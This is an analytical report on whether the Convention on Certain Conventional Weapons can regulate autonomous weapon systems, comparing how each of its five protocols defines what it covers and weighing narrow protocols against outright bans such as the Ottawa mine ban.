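# Can the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Regulate Autonomy? Weapon-by-Weapon Protocols, Outright Bans and AI-Enabled Weapons

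## What is the CCW, and what exactly is in dispute?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 United Nations treaty that prohibits or restricts the wartime use of particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and lasers designed to blind. It has 128 member states, and its formal name is *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all members has met under the treaty to discuss autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated by a person, select targets and apply force without further human intervention. In November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the members gave the group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, but postponed deciding whether it will be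 legally binding.

The CCW covers each kind of weapon in a separate agreement called a protocol. But autonomy is a capability that software can add to a drone, a missile or a gun turret. States and specialists disagree about whether separate protocols can govern such a capability, and about whether an outright ban would do so better.

### How the treaty is built

The treaty consists of a general convention and annexed protocols. The convention has eleven articles, none of which bans or limits any specific weapon. They set out when the rules apply, how a state joins or leaves, and how members can amend the text. The rules on weapons are in the protocols. In 1980, states adopted three protocols, covering weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. They added a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, rewrote the mines protocol in 1996,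 and added a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003.

A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two protocols of its choice and can accept others later. A new protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state has consented to it. A state can leave a single protocol with a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

Obligations therefore differ between members, sometimes for the same weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross's edition of the treaty, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), notes that the original mines protocol remained in force for a limited number of states that had not accepted the 1996 version. If one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it must still follow it toward each other. They must follow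 it toward the outsider only if the outsider accepts and applies the same rules and formally notifies the UN Secretary-General. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would work the same way, so a military power could decline it and stay in the CCW.

The treaty has also been extended to civil wars. In 1980 it covered only wars between states and certain wars of national liberation, which left out most civil wars. States extended the mines protocol to civil wars in 1996, and at a review conference in December 2001 they extended the other existing protocols too. *Second Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (Maresca, 2002) puts this first among the conference's major decisions. The amended article requires every party to a civil war on a member's territory, including rebels, to apply the rules. It excludes riots and isolated acts of violence, which are not legally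 armed conflicts. It also allows any protocol adopted after 1 January 2002 to widen or narrow this scope, so the drafters of a protocol on autonomous weapons could decide whether it applies in civil wars.

### The words of Article 8

Article 8 sets out how new protocols are added. Any member may propose "additional protocols relating to other categories of conventional weapons" that the existing ones do not cover. If a majority of members, and at least eighteen, agree, the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference and invites all states, including those outside the treaty. A review conference can also consider such proposals, and the article again refers there to "other categories of conventional weapons."

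The difficulty starts with the word "categories", which the convention doesn't define. It doesn't define "conventional weapons" either. If a category is a kind of device, such as a mine or a laser, autonomy seems a poor fit, because weapons that share it may have nothing else in common, whether size, ammunition or the wounds they cause. But a category could also be any set of weapons that share a relevant feature, in which case "weapons that select their own targets" is as valid a category as any other.

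Practice favours the looser reading. The 2003 protocol covers munitions of many kinds, defined by their condition after the fighting, when they have failed to explode or an army has left them behind. States have also discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for years with the protocols in mind. Under the mandate in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the group had to take into account "the example of existing protocols", and eleven states, among them Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a paper to that session titled "Draft Protocol VI". So Article 8 is probably not much of a legal barrier. The harder question is whether drafting methods developed for mines and lasers can be used to describe a capability precisely enough to regulate it.

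### The law that applies already

While states argue, international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to every other weapon. CCW members reaffirmed this in 2019, according to the ICRC position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Four IHL rules matter most here.

The first is distinction, which requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. Tanks, warships and military radars meet this test by their nature. A hill, a hotel with troops in it or a bridge that enemy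 forces are about to cross may meet it only temporarily. The status of people can change even faster. A soldier who surrenders, or whose wounds leave him defenceless, is no longer a lawful target, while a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities becomes one for as long as that participation lasts. Distinction also prohibits indiscriminate attacks and bans altogether any weapon that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.

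Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The attacker has to make this comparison before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable. Both the harm and the advantage depend on context, because the number of civilians near a target changes with the hour, and the value of destroying it can too.

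Under the rule of precautions, commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, must choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as possible, and must warn civilians of an attack where circumstances permit. If they learn that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack where feasible. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

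Finally, IHL bans weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. This rule protects combatants, and the CCW's preamble lists it among the treaty's foundations. It explains the protocols on undetectable fragments and blinding lasers fairly well. It seems less useful against autonomy, since a bullet from an autonomous gun causes the same wound as any other bullet. The legal argument about autonomous weapons is mostly about distinction, proportionality and precautions.

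States disagree about whether these rules are enough. JURIST reported that at the November 2026 conference, Russia argued that existing IHL already governs autonomous technologies, while most participating governments said the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. In the ICRC's view, existing IHL already imposes strict constraints on autonomous weapons, but states disagree about what those constraints are, so a treaty should spell them out and add to them.

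### What makes a weapon autonomous

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by how they come to strike. After a person activates one, its sensors measure things such as heat, movement, shape, weight or electromagnetic signals, and the system checks the readings against a "target profile". The profile is a generalized description of a kind of target, such as the shape, infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. When the readings match, the weapon applies force. The person who activated it chose or at least accepted the profile, but did not choose the particular object or person that set the weapon off, and likely does not know exactly when or where it will strike.

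The definition does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine meets it, because its pressure plate is a sensor and its target profile is anything heavy enough to press the plate. So do the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, the active protection systems that do much the same for armoured vehicles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. The definition excludes missiles that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target a person has already picked. It also excludes decision-support systems, software that recommends targets to people who then decide whether to attack. Delegates to the CCW talks have their own working characterization of what they call lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

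Apart from mines, militaries have mostly placed tight limits on their use of autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against incoming missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians, and with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC sees these limits weakening as militaries adopt swarms, offensive loitering munitions and AI in targeting.

The definition also shows why these weapons strain IHL. If nobody knows at activation what will trigger a strike, whoever activates the weapon has to judge in advance every strike that might follow, across the whole area and period in which it is active. How hard that is depends largely on the target profile. A weapon that responds to the sound, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one that targets the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over may well hit similar trucks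 full of fleeing civilians.

Lawyers disagree about whether such an attack begins when the weapon is activated or only when something sets it off. The ICRC argues for activation, because no further human step is needed after that and people must make the judgments IHL requires beforehand. It finds support in the CCW's amended mines protocol, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine. If an attack began only when the sensors found a match, the law would require a judgment at a point when no person need be involved. The ICRC's reading looks stronger for that reason, although it places heavy demands on commanders.

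### Three choices, not one

The dispute over whether to use CCW protocols or an outright prohibition involves at least three decisions, which states can make separately.

One question is what the rule attaches to. Every weapons rule needs a regulatory hook, a feature that identifies what the rule covers. The hook can be a type of weapon, such as a laser designed to blind, or a function, such as selecting and striking targets without human intervention. It can also combine a function with a class of target, as in the special rule the ICRC wants for autonomous weapons that target people directly. That hook doesn't depend on what the weapon is made of.

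Rules also differ in how strict they are. A prohibition forbids a weapon or a use in all circumstances, while a restriction permits it under conditions. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons so broadly that a ban on all of them would cover ships' missile defences, and it does not ask for such a ban. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) describes a narrower aim: to stop armies from using the autonomous weapons it considers least acceptable. It favours a two-tier approach. The first tier would prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as weapons that target people. The second would limit the targets, duration, area and number of strikes of all other autonomous weapons, and require human supervision.

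Another question is whether states should make the rule in a CCW protocol or in a separate treaty. States have used both for landmines. They restricted them in the CCW in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, and in 1997 a large majority of states banned anti-personnel mines in a separate convention.

Either a CCW protocol or a separate treaty can contain a ban or milder restrictions, though that history may be why people tend to associate protocols with mild rules and separate treaties with bans. The 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers bans the use of a narrow class of weapons and forbids their transfer to anyone. It covers only laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with ordinary corrective lenses, and it expressly excludes blinding that happens as a side effect of other legitimate military lasers. By contrast, a separate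 convention agreed at The Hague in 1907 placed restrictions on submarine contact mines, including a requirement that certain mines become harmless once the user loses control of them. States had therefore set conditions on weapons that go off without a human decision more than seventy years before the CCW.

The choices do affect one another. A wider hook covers more of the weapons that armies already rely on, which makes a total ban harder to accept. The CCW also adopts decisions only when no member objects, which affects how strict a protocol can be. But settling one choice does not settle the others. In October 2026, for example, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed twenty-five days of talks in 2027 on a sixth CCW protocol. They chose the forum but left the strictness of the rules to the negotiators. Løvold (2026) observed in *Cross-regional group of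 seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that their text outlined no specific prohibitions or restrictions.

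## How does each existing protocol identify what it regulates?

Each of the five CCW protocols uses a different test to identify what it regulates. Protocol I identifies weapons by the injury they cause, Protocol II by what sets them off, Protocol III by what they are mainly designed to do, Protocol IV by their design purpose within a single technology, and Protocol V by the condition of munitions after the fighting. These remain the treaty's only models because the November 2026 Review Conference ended without launching negotiations on legal rules for autonomous weapons, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

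### Fragments that X-rays miss

Protocol I is a single sentence that prohibits the use of any weapon whose "primary effect" is to wound people with fragments that X-rays cannot find in the body. The Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* gives small pieces of glass and plastic as examples. The protocol has no definitions, list of weapons or exceptions, so it would apply equally to a grenade, a shell, a bomb or a device that nobody had thought of in 1980.

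Protocol I bans only weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. The word "primary" narrows the ban, as exceptions do in the other protocols. A steel grenade with a plastic handle may leave plastic in a wound, but the grenade is outside the ban because the steel causes most of the damage. The protocol sets no threshold for how much of the injury the undetectable fragments must cause.

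Summaries of the protocol often present this effect as a purpose. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), for example, describes the banned weapons as "designed to injure" with undetectable fragments, but the treaty contains no such condition. Suppose a manufacturer switches to plastic casings to save weight, and plastic fragments become the main cause of injury. Under the treaty's wording, an army could not use the weapon, whatever the manufacturer intended. Under UNODA's wording, the army could argue that the weapon was not designed to injure in that way. The two tests will usually give the same result, since the material of a fragment is a design choice. But an effect is harder to dispute than an intention, and this difference matters a good deal in the later protocols.

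### What sets a mine off

Protocol II exists in a 1980 version and a much longer 1996 version, and both define a mine by its position and its trigger. The ICRC's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1980) defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground or another surface and designed to explode at "the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". The definition applies regardless of size, casing or type of fuse, so it covers both a munition with a pressure plate and one with a magnetic sensor.

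The protocol also sorts other explosive devices by their triggers. A booby-trap goes off unexpectedly when a person disturbs something that looks harmless or does something that seems safe. "Other devices" are hand-placed munitions that an operator or a timer sets off. So the same artillery shell could be a mine if buried with a pressure fuse, a booby-trap if wired to a door, or an "other device" if detonated by radio.

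The 1996 version added a separate definition of anti-personnel mines, which covers those "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. An anti-vehicle mine that a heavy footstep can also set off may therefore fall outside the stricter rules if it was designed mainly for use against vehicles. Neither version applies to anti-ship mines at sea or in inland waterways, although these have similar triggers.

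Some of the 1996 rules address very specific behaviour. One prohibits mechanisms designed specifically to detonate a mine when an ordinary mine detector comes near. Another prohibits using a mine that deactivates itself if its anti-handling device can keep working afterwards. An anti-handling device sets a mine off when someone tampers with it.

Once a weapon falls under the protocol, many of the limits depend on where it is used. The 1980 version barred hand-placed mines, booby-traps and other devices from towns and villages where ground combat was neither happening nor imminent. It allowed them on or close to an enemy military objective, or where the user protected civilians with measures such as warning signs, sentries or fences. The 1996 version keeps a similar rule for booby-traps and other devices, and adds more detailed conditions for anti-personnel mines. If hand-placed anti-personnel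 mines do not destroy and deactivate themselves to the required standard, soldiers must place them inside a marked perimeter, monitor the area and keep civilians out with fences or other means. They must also clear the mines before they leave, unless another state's forces take over those duties.

Mines that throw their fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees are an exception. Soldiers may use them for up to 72 hours without the marked and fenced perimeter if the unit that placed them stays in the immediate vicinity and monitors the area to keep civilians out.

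The protocol identifies banned booby-traps in yet another way, by what they are attached to. It bans traps connected with wounded or dead people, graves, medical equipment, children's toys, food, religious objects and animals, among other things. It also bans traps connected with kitchen utensils, except in military establishments.

### The numbers in the 1996 annex

The 1980 protocol on mines left its technical standards vague. An army could scatter mines from aircraft or artillery only in an area that was or contained a military objective, and only if it could accurately record their location or fitted each one with an "effective neutralizing mechanism". This mechanism had to make the mine harmless once it no longer served its military purpose, but the protocol gave no deadline or acceptable failure rate.

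The amended version, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), supplies both in a technical annex. The annex contains three main numerical standards for anti-personnel mines:

- **Detectability:** the mine must give common detection equipment a signal at least as strong as that from 8 grammes of iron in a single piece.
- **Self-destruction:** no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days of being laid.
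- **Self-deactivation:** a back-up feature must ensure that no more than one activated mine in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

A mine self-deactivates when a component it needs, such as a battery, runs out permanently. The mine no longer functions, though its explosive may remain. If an army lays 10,000 activated mines, at most 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most 10 may still function after 120 days. So if 1,000 remain after 30 days and none destroys itself later, self-deactivation has to disable at least 99% of them.

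The detectability standard applies to all anti-personnel mines. The other two standards apply only to those delivered remotely or laid by hand outside marked areas. Mines delivered by a land-based system from less than 500 metres away do not count as remotely delivered, provided that the user follows the rules for other mines.

These standards specify performance and leave the engineering to the manufacturer. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* summarizes the detectability rule as a requirement for enough metal, but the annex accepts any "material or device" that produces the required signal. For mines made before 1997, an army can attach something suitable before laying them, as long as it is not easy to remove. The two failure rates apply to mines as a group, so only tests on a large number can measure them. Taking one mine apart shows whether it has a self-destruction mechanism, but not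 whether that mechanism fails 5% of the time or 15%.

The annex also sets precise requirements for warning signs. A triangular sign must measure at least 28 by 20 centimetres and a square one at least 15 centimetres on each side. Signs must be red or orange with a yellow reflecting border, and carry the word "mines" in one of the treaty's six official languages and in the local language or languages.

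The precision has limits, though. On joining, a state could declare that it needed more time and postpone the self-destruction and self-deactivation standards for older mines for up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force. It could similarly delay making older mines detectable. The numerical standards also do not apply to anti-vehicle mines. According to an ICRC factsheet (2023), remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need a mechanism to destroy or neutralize themselves only "to the extent feasible". Hand-laid anti-vehicle mines have no self-destruction requirement.

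### Fire and the designer's purpose

Protocol III covers incendiary weapons, which it defines as weapons "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people with flame or heat. The flame or heat must come from a chemical reaction of a substance delivered to the target. Examples include flamethrowers, shells, rockets, grenades, mines, bombs and fougasses, which are improvised charges that throw out burning fuel. The definition covers very different kinds of weapons but depends on a physical process, so a device that burned people with a beam of energy would fall outside it.

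Two groups of munitions are exempt. The first is munitions whose incendiary effects are incidental, such as flares, tracer rounds and smoke shells. The second is munitions that combine an incendiary effect with penetration, blast or fragmentation, such as some armour-piercing shells. These are exempt only if the incendiary effect is designed for use against military objectives, such as vehicles, aircraft or installations, and not specifically to burn people.

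Under Protocol III, two shells can burn a person equally badly and receive different legal treatment, because one was designed to start fires and the other to make smoke. The lawyer Natalie Nunn, in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), notes long-running debates over which munitions the phrase "primarily designed" covers. Nunn concludes that rules based on functions and effects last better than rules based on categories. This seems right about functions and effects, but Protocol III is a slightly awkward example of a rule based on a category, because its definition applies whether the weapon is a bomb or a flamethrower. Its weakness is that it uses purpose as the test, and the state that makes or buys a munition is also best placed to describe what it is for.

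Even weapons that clearly meet the definition remain lawful in many situations. The protocol prohibits attacking civilians with incendiary weapons, but general IHL already prohibits attacks on civilians. The protocol's main addition is to restrict attacks on military objectives within a "concentration of civilians", which includes inhabited parts of cities and temporary gatherings such as a column of refugees. An army may never attack such an objective with air-delivered incendiary weapons. It may use ground-launched ones if the objective is clearly separated from the civilians and the army takes all feasible precautions to confine the fire to the objective and limit harm to civilians.

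This distinction depends on how the weapon reaches the target, so the same burning substance can be forbidden in a bomb and permitted in an artillery shell. The protocol doesn't explain the distinction or define "air-delivered". It also prohibits setting fire to forests and other plant cover, unless the enemy is using them for concealment or they are themselves military objectives. It doesn't otherwise limit the use of incendiary weapons against soldiers away from civilians.

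### Lasers that blind

Protocol IV comes closest to the usual picture of a CCW protocol, in which one ban covers one technology. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), the ICRC proposed in 1994 to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. Several governments were willing to ban blinding with lasers but would not ban blinding weapons without naming the type. The limit to lasers was therefore a political choice that the structure of the CCW did not require.

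Armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with one could face war crimes charges. The negotiators therefore dropped a draft article that directly prohibited using laser beams to blind people. They instead required states to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid causing permanent blindness when their forces use lasers.

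The negotiators also argued over one word in the ban on blinding lasers. The United States wanted the ban to cover lasers "specifically designed" to blind, and explained that this included a laser with blinding as one of several functions. The French delegation understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any dual-purpose weapon. The British preferred "primarily". At the ICRC's urging, the negotiators wrote the American explanation into the protocol, so the ban applies whether blinding is the weapon's "sole combat function" or one of several.

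No delegation proposed a technical description of the banned laser, and the ICRC thought that writing one would be extremely difficult and cause a long delay. The protocol therefore contains no limits on power, wavelength or range. The sales leaflet for a 1995 portable laser from Norinco, a Chinese arms company, listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among its major applications. The maker of an American rifle-mounted laser from the same year described its main purpose as detecting and jamming optical equipment, but the laser could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. An inspector could not tell from measuring the beams which laser was designed to blind, and would need the leaflet, the specifications and probably the training manuals.

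The protocol contains one number, in its definition of permanent blindness. The loss of sight must be irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling. The protocol equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200 on the Snellen scale, measured with both eyes. A person at this threshold must be 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 200 feet.

Eye specialists advised against using this measure. Doswald-Beck reports that Professor Marshall, an expert on laser injuries, told delegates that acuity mainly measures blurred vision, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. Acuity also doesn't measure loss of the field of vision. Marshall recommended describing the disability without a figure. A few delegations insisted on a number because they wanted a way to establish violations, and one added that weapons designers needed it. The result was both a description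 and a figure. A more basic problem with the figure is that an eye test can show that a victim is blind, but the ban depends on what the weapon was designed to do.

The exception for incidental blinding is harder to apply than it looks because it extends to lasers used against optical equipment. If a laser disables a camera and also blinds a soldier nearby, the blinding is plausibly incidental. But a laser aimed at ordinary binoculars leaves them intact and blinds whoever is looking through them. Doswald-Beck argues that the exception cannot cover this case, because the blinding is direct and deliberate. That is the more natural reading of "incidental", although the protocol doesn't explicitly settle the point.

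Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that a ban would require verification measures, which there was no time to negotiate, so the final protocol prohibits only use and transfer.

### What the fighting leaves behind

Protocol V covers explosive remnants of war, which it divides into two kinds. Unexploded ordnance is munitions that were prepared for use and used in an armed conflict, and that should have exploded but did not. Abandoned ordnance is munitions, armed or not, that a party to the conflict did not use but left behind or dumped, and no longer controls.

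These definitions depend on what has happened to a munition, and almost any conventional explosive can meet them. In *A new protocol on explosive remnants of war*, Maresca mentions artillery shells, hand grenades, mortar shells, cluster submunitions, aircraft bombs and missiles. The negotiators briefly considered listing the munitions most likely to cause problems, but few supported the idea. The breadth was deliberate, and the preamble of the United Nations' *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* describes the measures as "of a generic nature".

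The protocol covers abandoned ordnance because clearance organizations pointed out that they had to deal with large stockpiles as well as duds. The existing technical definitions did not seem to include munitions that soldiers had stored near a battlefield but not prepared for use, so the negotiators wrote a new definition.

The main exception is for mines, booby-traps and the other devices covered by amended Protocol II, which already had their own clearance rules. States had also decided to discuss anti-vehicle mines separately. Many governments think that an anti-vehicle mine in the ground that has not yet been triggered is working as intended, whereas an unexploded shell has malfunctioned.

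Protocol V requires each party to mark and clear explosive remnants of war in the territory it controls after active hostilities end, but it bans no weapon. A party that fired the munitions but does not control the territory must provide help where feasible, such as money, equipment or experts. Parties must also record what they fired or abandoned, as far as practicable, and share that information. These duties do not apply to remnants already in a state's territory when the protocol took effect for it, although affected states have a right to seek help with those.

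### Only one protocol is about a single technology

The table compares how each protocol identifies what it regulates, from the viewpoint of an inspector who has to decide whether the protocol applies and whether anyone has broken it. The inspector is hypothetical because, as the Arms Control Association notes, the CCW has no verification system.

| Protocol | Regulatory hook | What an inspector would have to look at | Main exception |
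|---|---|---|---|
| I: undetectable fragments | Effect: the weapon injures mainly with fragments that X-rays miss | The material of the fragments and X-rays of wounds | No written exception, but weapons with a different primary effect fall outside |
| II: mines and booby-traps | Trigger: for mines, the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle | The fuse and, for the 1996 rules, detector readings, test results, fences, signs and records | Anti-ship mines at sea or in inland waterways |
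| III: incendiary weapons | Primary design purpose: to start fires or burn people through a chemical reaction | Design documents and the contents of the munition, then the route of delivery and the location of civilians | Munitions with incidental or certain combined incendiary effects |
| IV: blinding lasers | Specific design purpose, within one technology | Specifications, sales material and training manuals | Incidental blinding, including from lasers used against optical equipment |
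| V: explosive remnants | Aftermath: munitions that failed to explode or that a party abandoned | The ground after the fighting and records of what each party fired or left | Mines, booby-traps and other devices |

Only Protocol IV concerns one technology. Protocol II defines mines by how they function, and Protocol III requires a chemical reaction but applies to many kinds of weapon. Protocols I and V apply across weapon types. The existing texts therefore give little support to the objection that autonomy cannot fit into the CCW because it is not a type of weapon.

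However, states seem to have accepted the broadest criteria for what a protocol covers where the obligations demanded relatively little of them. Nunn's Lieber Institute article observes that states adopted Protocol I without widespread battlefield use of the weapons it bans. Protocol V covers munitions that every army has, but its binding duties mostly begin after the fighting ends. In the same negotiations, states found it much harder to agree on limits on the weapons themselves. As Maresca recounts, Switzerland proposed that cluster submunitions should have self-destruction features, and the ICRC wanted to prohibit their use against military targets in or near concentrations of civilians. China, Russia and Pakistan had reservations about the cost of such features and of altering or destroying existing stocks, while Russia and the United States considered existing law on targeting adequate.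 Neither proposal became part of the protocol, and even its measures to make munitions more reliable are voluntary.

Protocol II comes closest to a counterexample, because it uses a functional definition to limit weapons that many armies owned. But it mostly sets conditions on those weapons rather than banning them outright. The protocols therefore provide good evidence that states can define a wide class of weapons by something other than type, but little evidence that they will agree to ban such a class once armies depend on it. How much the protocols changed what armies did is a separate question.

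### Hooks for software and hooks for objects

The ICRC points out that the existing rules on particular kinds of weapon, including incendiary ones, already apply to autonomous versions of them. For example, Protocol III covers a drone that selects its own targets and drops an incendiary bomb. It applies because the bomb is incendiary, and the rule would be the same if a person had chosen the target.

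Several of the protocols' criteria depend on a physical object or a wound. An X-ray can be used to check for glass in a body, and a detector can respond to a mass equivalent to 8 grammes of iron. The chemical reaction in Protocol III and the visual acuity test in Protocol IV also depend on matter and bodies. Software produces no signal comparable to those an X-ray or detector picks up, and changing it need not alter the injury that a weapon causes.

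The trigger in Protocol II's definition of a mine is the best candidate for transfer to autonomous weapons. It links an event in the world to the use of force, and that link doesn't require a pressure plate. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Drafters would have to drop the rest of the definition, because it covers only munitions placed on or near a surface, which excludes a drone circling overhead. Whether they can turn the trigger into a workable definition of an autonomous function is a separate question.

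A rule on software could also use design purpose, for instance by covering software that developers built to attack people. As with the lasers, an inspector would depend on documents in which the developer describes that purpose. An update could also change what the software does after the inspection.

Other techniques regulate how an army uses a weapon, so they don't depend much on what it is made of. A treaty could restrict autonomous weapons to certain places, as the mines protocol does, or require them to shut down after a fixed time and cap the proportion that fail to shut down. Engineers could test that proportion much as they test a batch of mines, although results from one environment may predict behavior in another less reliably for complex software than for a battery running down. Protocol V's duty to record what an army fired, and where, also has a fairly direct equivalent. Nunn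 suggests that states could require audit logs and records of where an army used an autonomous system and with what settings.

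## Have narrow protocols or total bans worked better?

Total bans have removed far more weapons from arsenals than the CCW protocols have, but mostly in states that had no urgent need for them. Members of the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions have destroyed tens of millions of weapons. China, Russia and the United States joined neither convention, but all three accepted the CCW protocols, which generally require less of them. The most successful protocol banned blinding lasers, which armies had barely begun to field.

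Two of the protocols provide little evidence of whether narrow rules work. Protocol I bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, but no army is known to have depended on such weapons, so the ban took away nothing that armies relied on. Protocol V qualifies many of its duties on explosive remnants with phrases such as "where feasible", which makes a breach hard to prove. The protocols on lasers, incendiary weapons and mines provide more evidence.

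### Blinding lasers

From the mid-1960s, militaries in roughly thirty countries took an interest in lasers, and some programmes went beyond range-finding and targeting. During the Falklands War in 1982, Britain equipped ships with a laser to dazzle Argentine pilots, but the crews did not use it in action. By the early 1990s the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, the Laser Countermeasure System, and by 1995 Norinco was offering a portable laser, the ZM-87, for sale.

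The United States at first opposed a ban, but in September 1995, before the protocol existed, the Defense Department renounced the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The army cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System in October, as negotiators in Vienna were completing the protocol's text. Norinco reportedly stopped making the ZM-87 around 2000, after building about two dozen.

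No army is confirmed to have used a prohibited laser in combat since then. The closest case was in 2003, when someone near the border between the two Koreas pointed a laser, reportedly a ZM-87, at two American helicopters. North Korea has never joined the CCW.

Dazzlers, which are meant to blind people only for a moment, stayed legal. From 2006, American soldiers in Iraq fixed green lasers to their rifles to warn drivers approaching checkpoints, and careless use injured some soldiers' eyes. In 2018 the United States accused China of injuring two airmen with a laser near its base in Djibouti. In 2023 the Philippines said a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded members of a Philippine crew. China denied both accusations. Whether a beam dazzles or blinds can depend on its power, the distance and how long it rests on the eye, so a lawful device can still cause the injury the protocol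 was meant to prevent.

It is hard to say how much credit Protocol IV deserves. Nunn, writing for the Lieber Institute, takes it as proof that an early, precise ban can steer a weapon's development, but the order of events supports a more modest reading. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, governments gradually came to see blinding as unacceptable, and the largest military power gave up its programme shortly before the text was final. The campaign probably did more than the protocol's wording. Still, no army has openly gone back to blinding people with lasers, even though lasers have become much cheaper and more powerful since 1995, and having a written rule may well have helped.

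### Incendiary weapons and white phosphorus

White phosphorus catches fire on contact with air and gives off thick white smoke. Armies use it to hide troops, mark targets and light up the ground at night. It also causes deep burns, and particles left in a wound can reignite when doctors remove the dressing. Protocol III defines incendiary weapons by their design purpose, so it does not cover most white phosphorus munitions, which manufacturers design to produce smoke or light.

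The best-known cases of white phosphorus use come from Iraq, Gaza and Lebanon. After the battle of Fallujah in November 2004, American artillerymen wrote in an army magazine that they had fired white phosphorus at insurgents in trenches to drive them into the open, where high explosive could kill them. In Gaza in the winter of 2008–2009, Israel fired white phosphorus shells that burst in the air over populated areas, each scattering more than a hundred burning felt wedges. Some hit the headquarters of the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Israel described the shells as smoke munitions and said in 2013 that it would stop using them in populated areas, with some exceptions. In October 2023 Israeli forces fired white phosphorus again, over Gaza and southern Lebanon.

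Critics usually blame the definition for these cases, but membership was a problem too. The United States accepted Protocol III only in 2009, with a reservation that lets it use incendiary weapons among civilians if it judges that they would cause less harm than the alternatives. Israel has never accepted it. A better definition would not have bound either state at the time, but it would have deprived them of the argument that they were using an ordinary smoke shell.

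States that did accept Protocol III have also used weapons that plainly meet its definition of an incendiary weapon. Russia has fired incendiary rockets from the ground at and around Ukrainian towns, and the protocol restricts these less than incendiary bombs dropped from aircraft. Since 2024 Ukraine has flown drones that pour burning thermite on Russian positions hidden in lines of trees. These drone attacks are probably lawful, because the protocol doesn't protect soldiers who are away from civilians or the trees that conceal them. Protocol III seems to have added to the stigma around napalm, and the United States finished destroying its Vietnam-era stock in 2001. But American aircraft dropped a similar firebomb, the Mark 77, in Iraq in 2003.

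### Why states went from the mines protocol to a ban

The amended mines protocol of 1996 disappointed many of the states that negotiated it, because it still allowed armies to make, store and lay anti-personnel mines under certain conditions. Canada invited the dissatisfied governments to write their own treaty, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The Ottawa Convention took effect in 1999. It outlaws the production, use, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

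The Mine Ban Treaty's clearest result is the destruction of stockpiles. By late 2025, 94 members had finished destroying theirs, more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Greece and Ukraine had not, although their deadlines passed in 2008 and 2010. Clearing mined land has gone more slowly. Members had hoped to finish by 2025, but only five have done so since 2014.

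States outside the convention also changed their behaviour. The United States never joined, because it wanted mines for the defence of South Korea. Yet Abramson recounts that for about three decades it made no new mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It gave none to other countries until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. This restraint rested on policy, which a government can change quickly. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that drops geographic limits and lets regional commanders decide on the use of self-deactivating mines.

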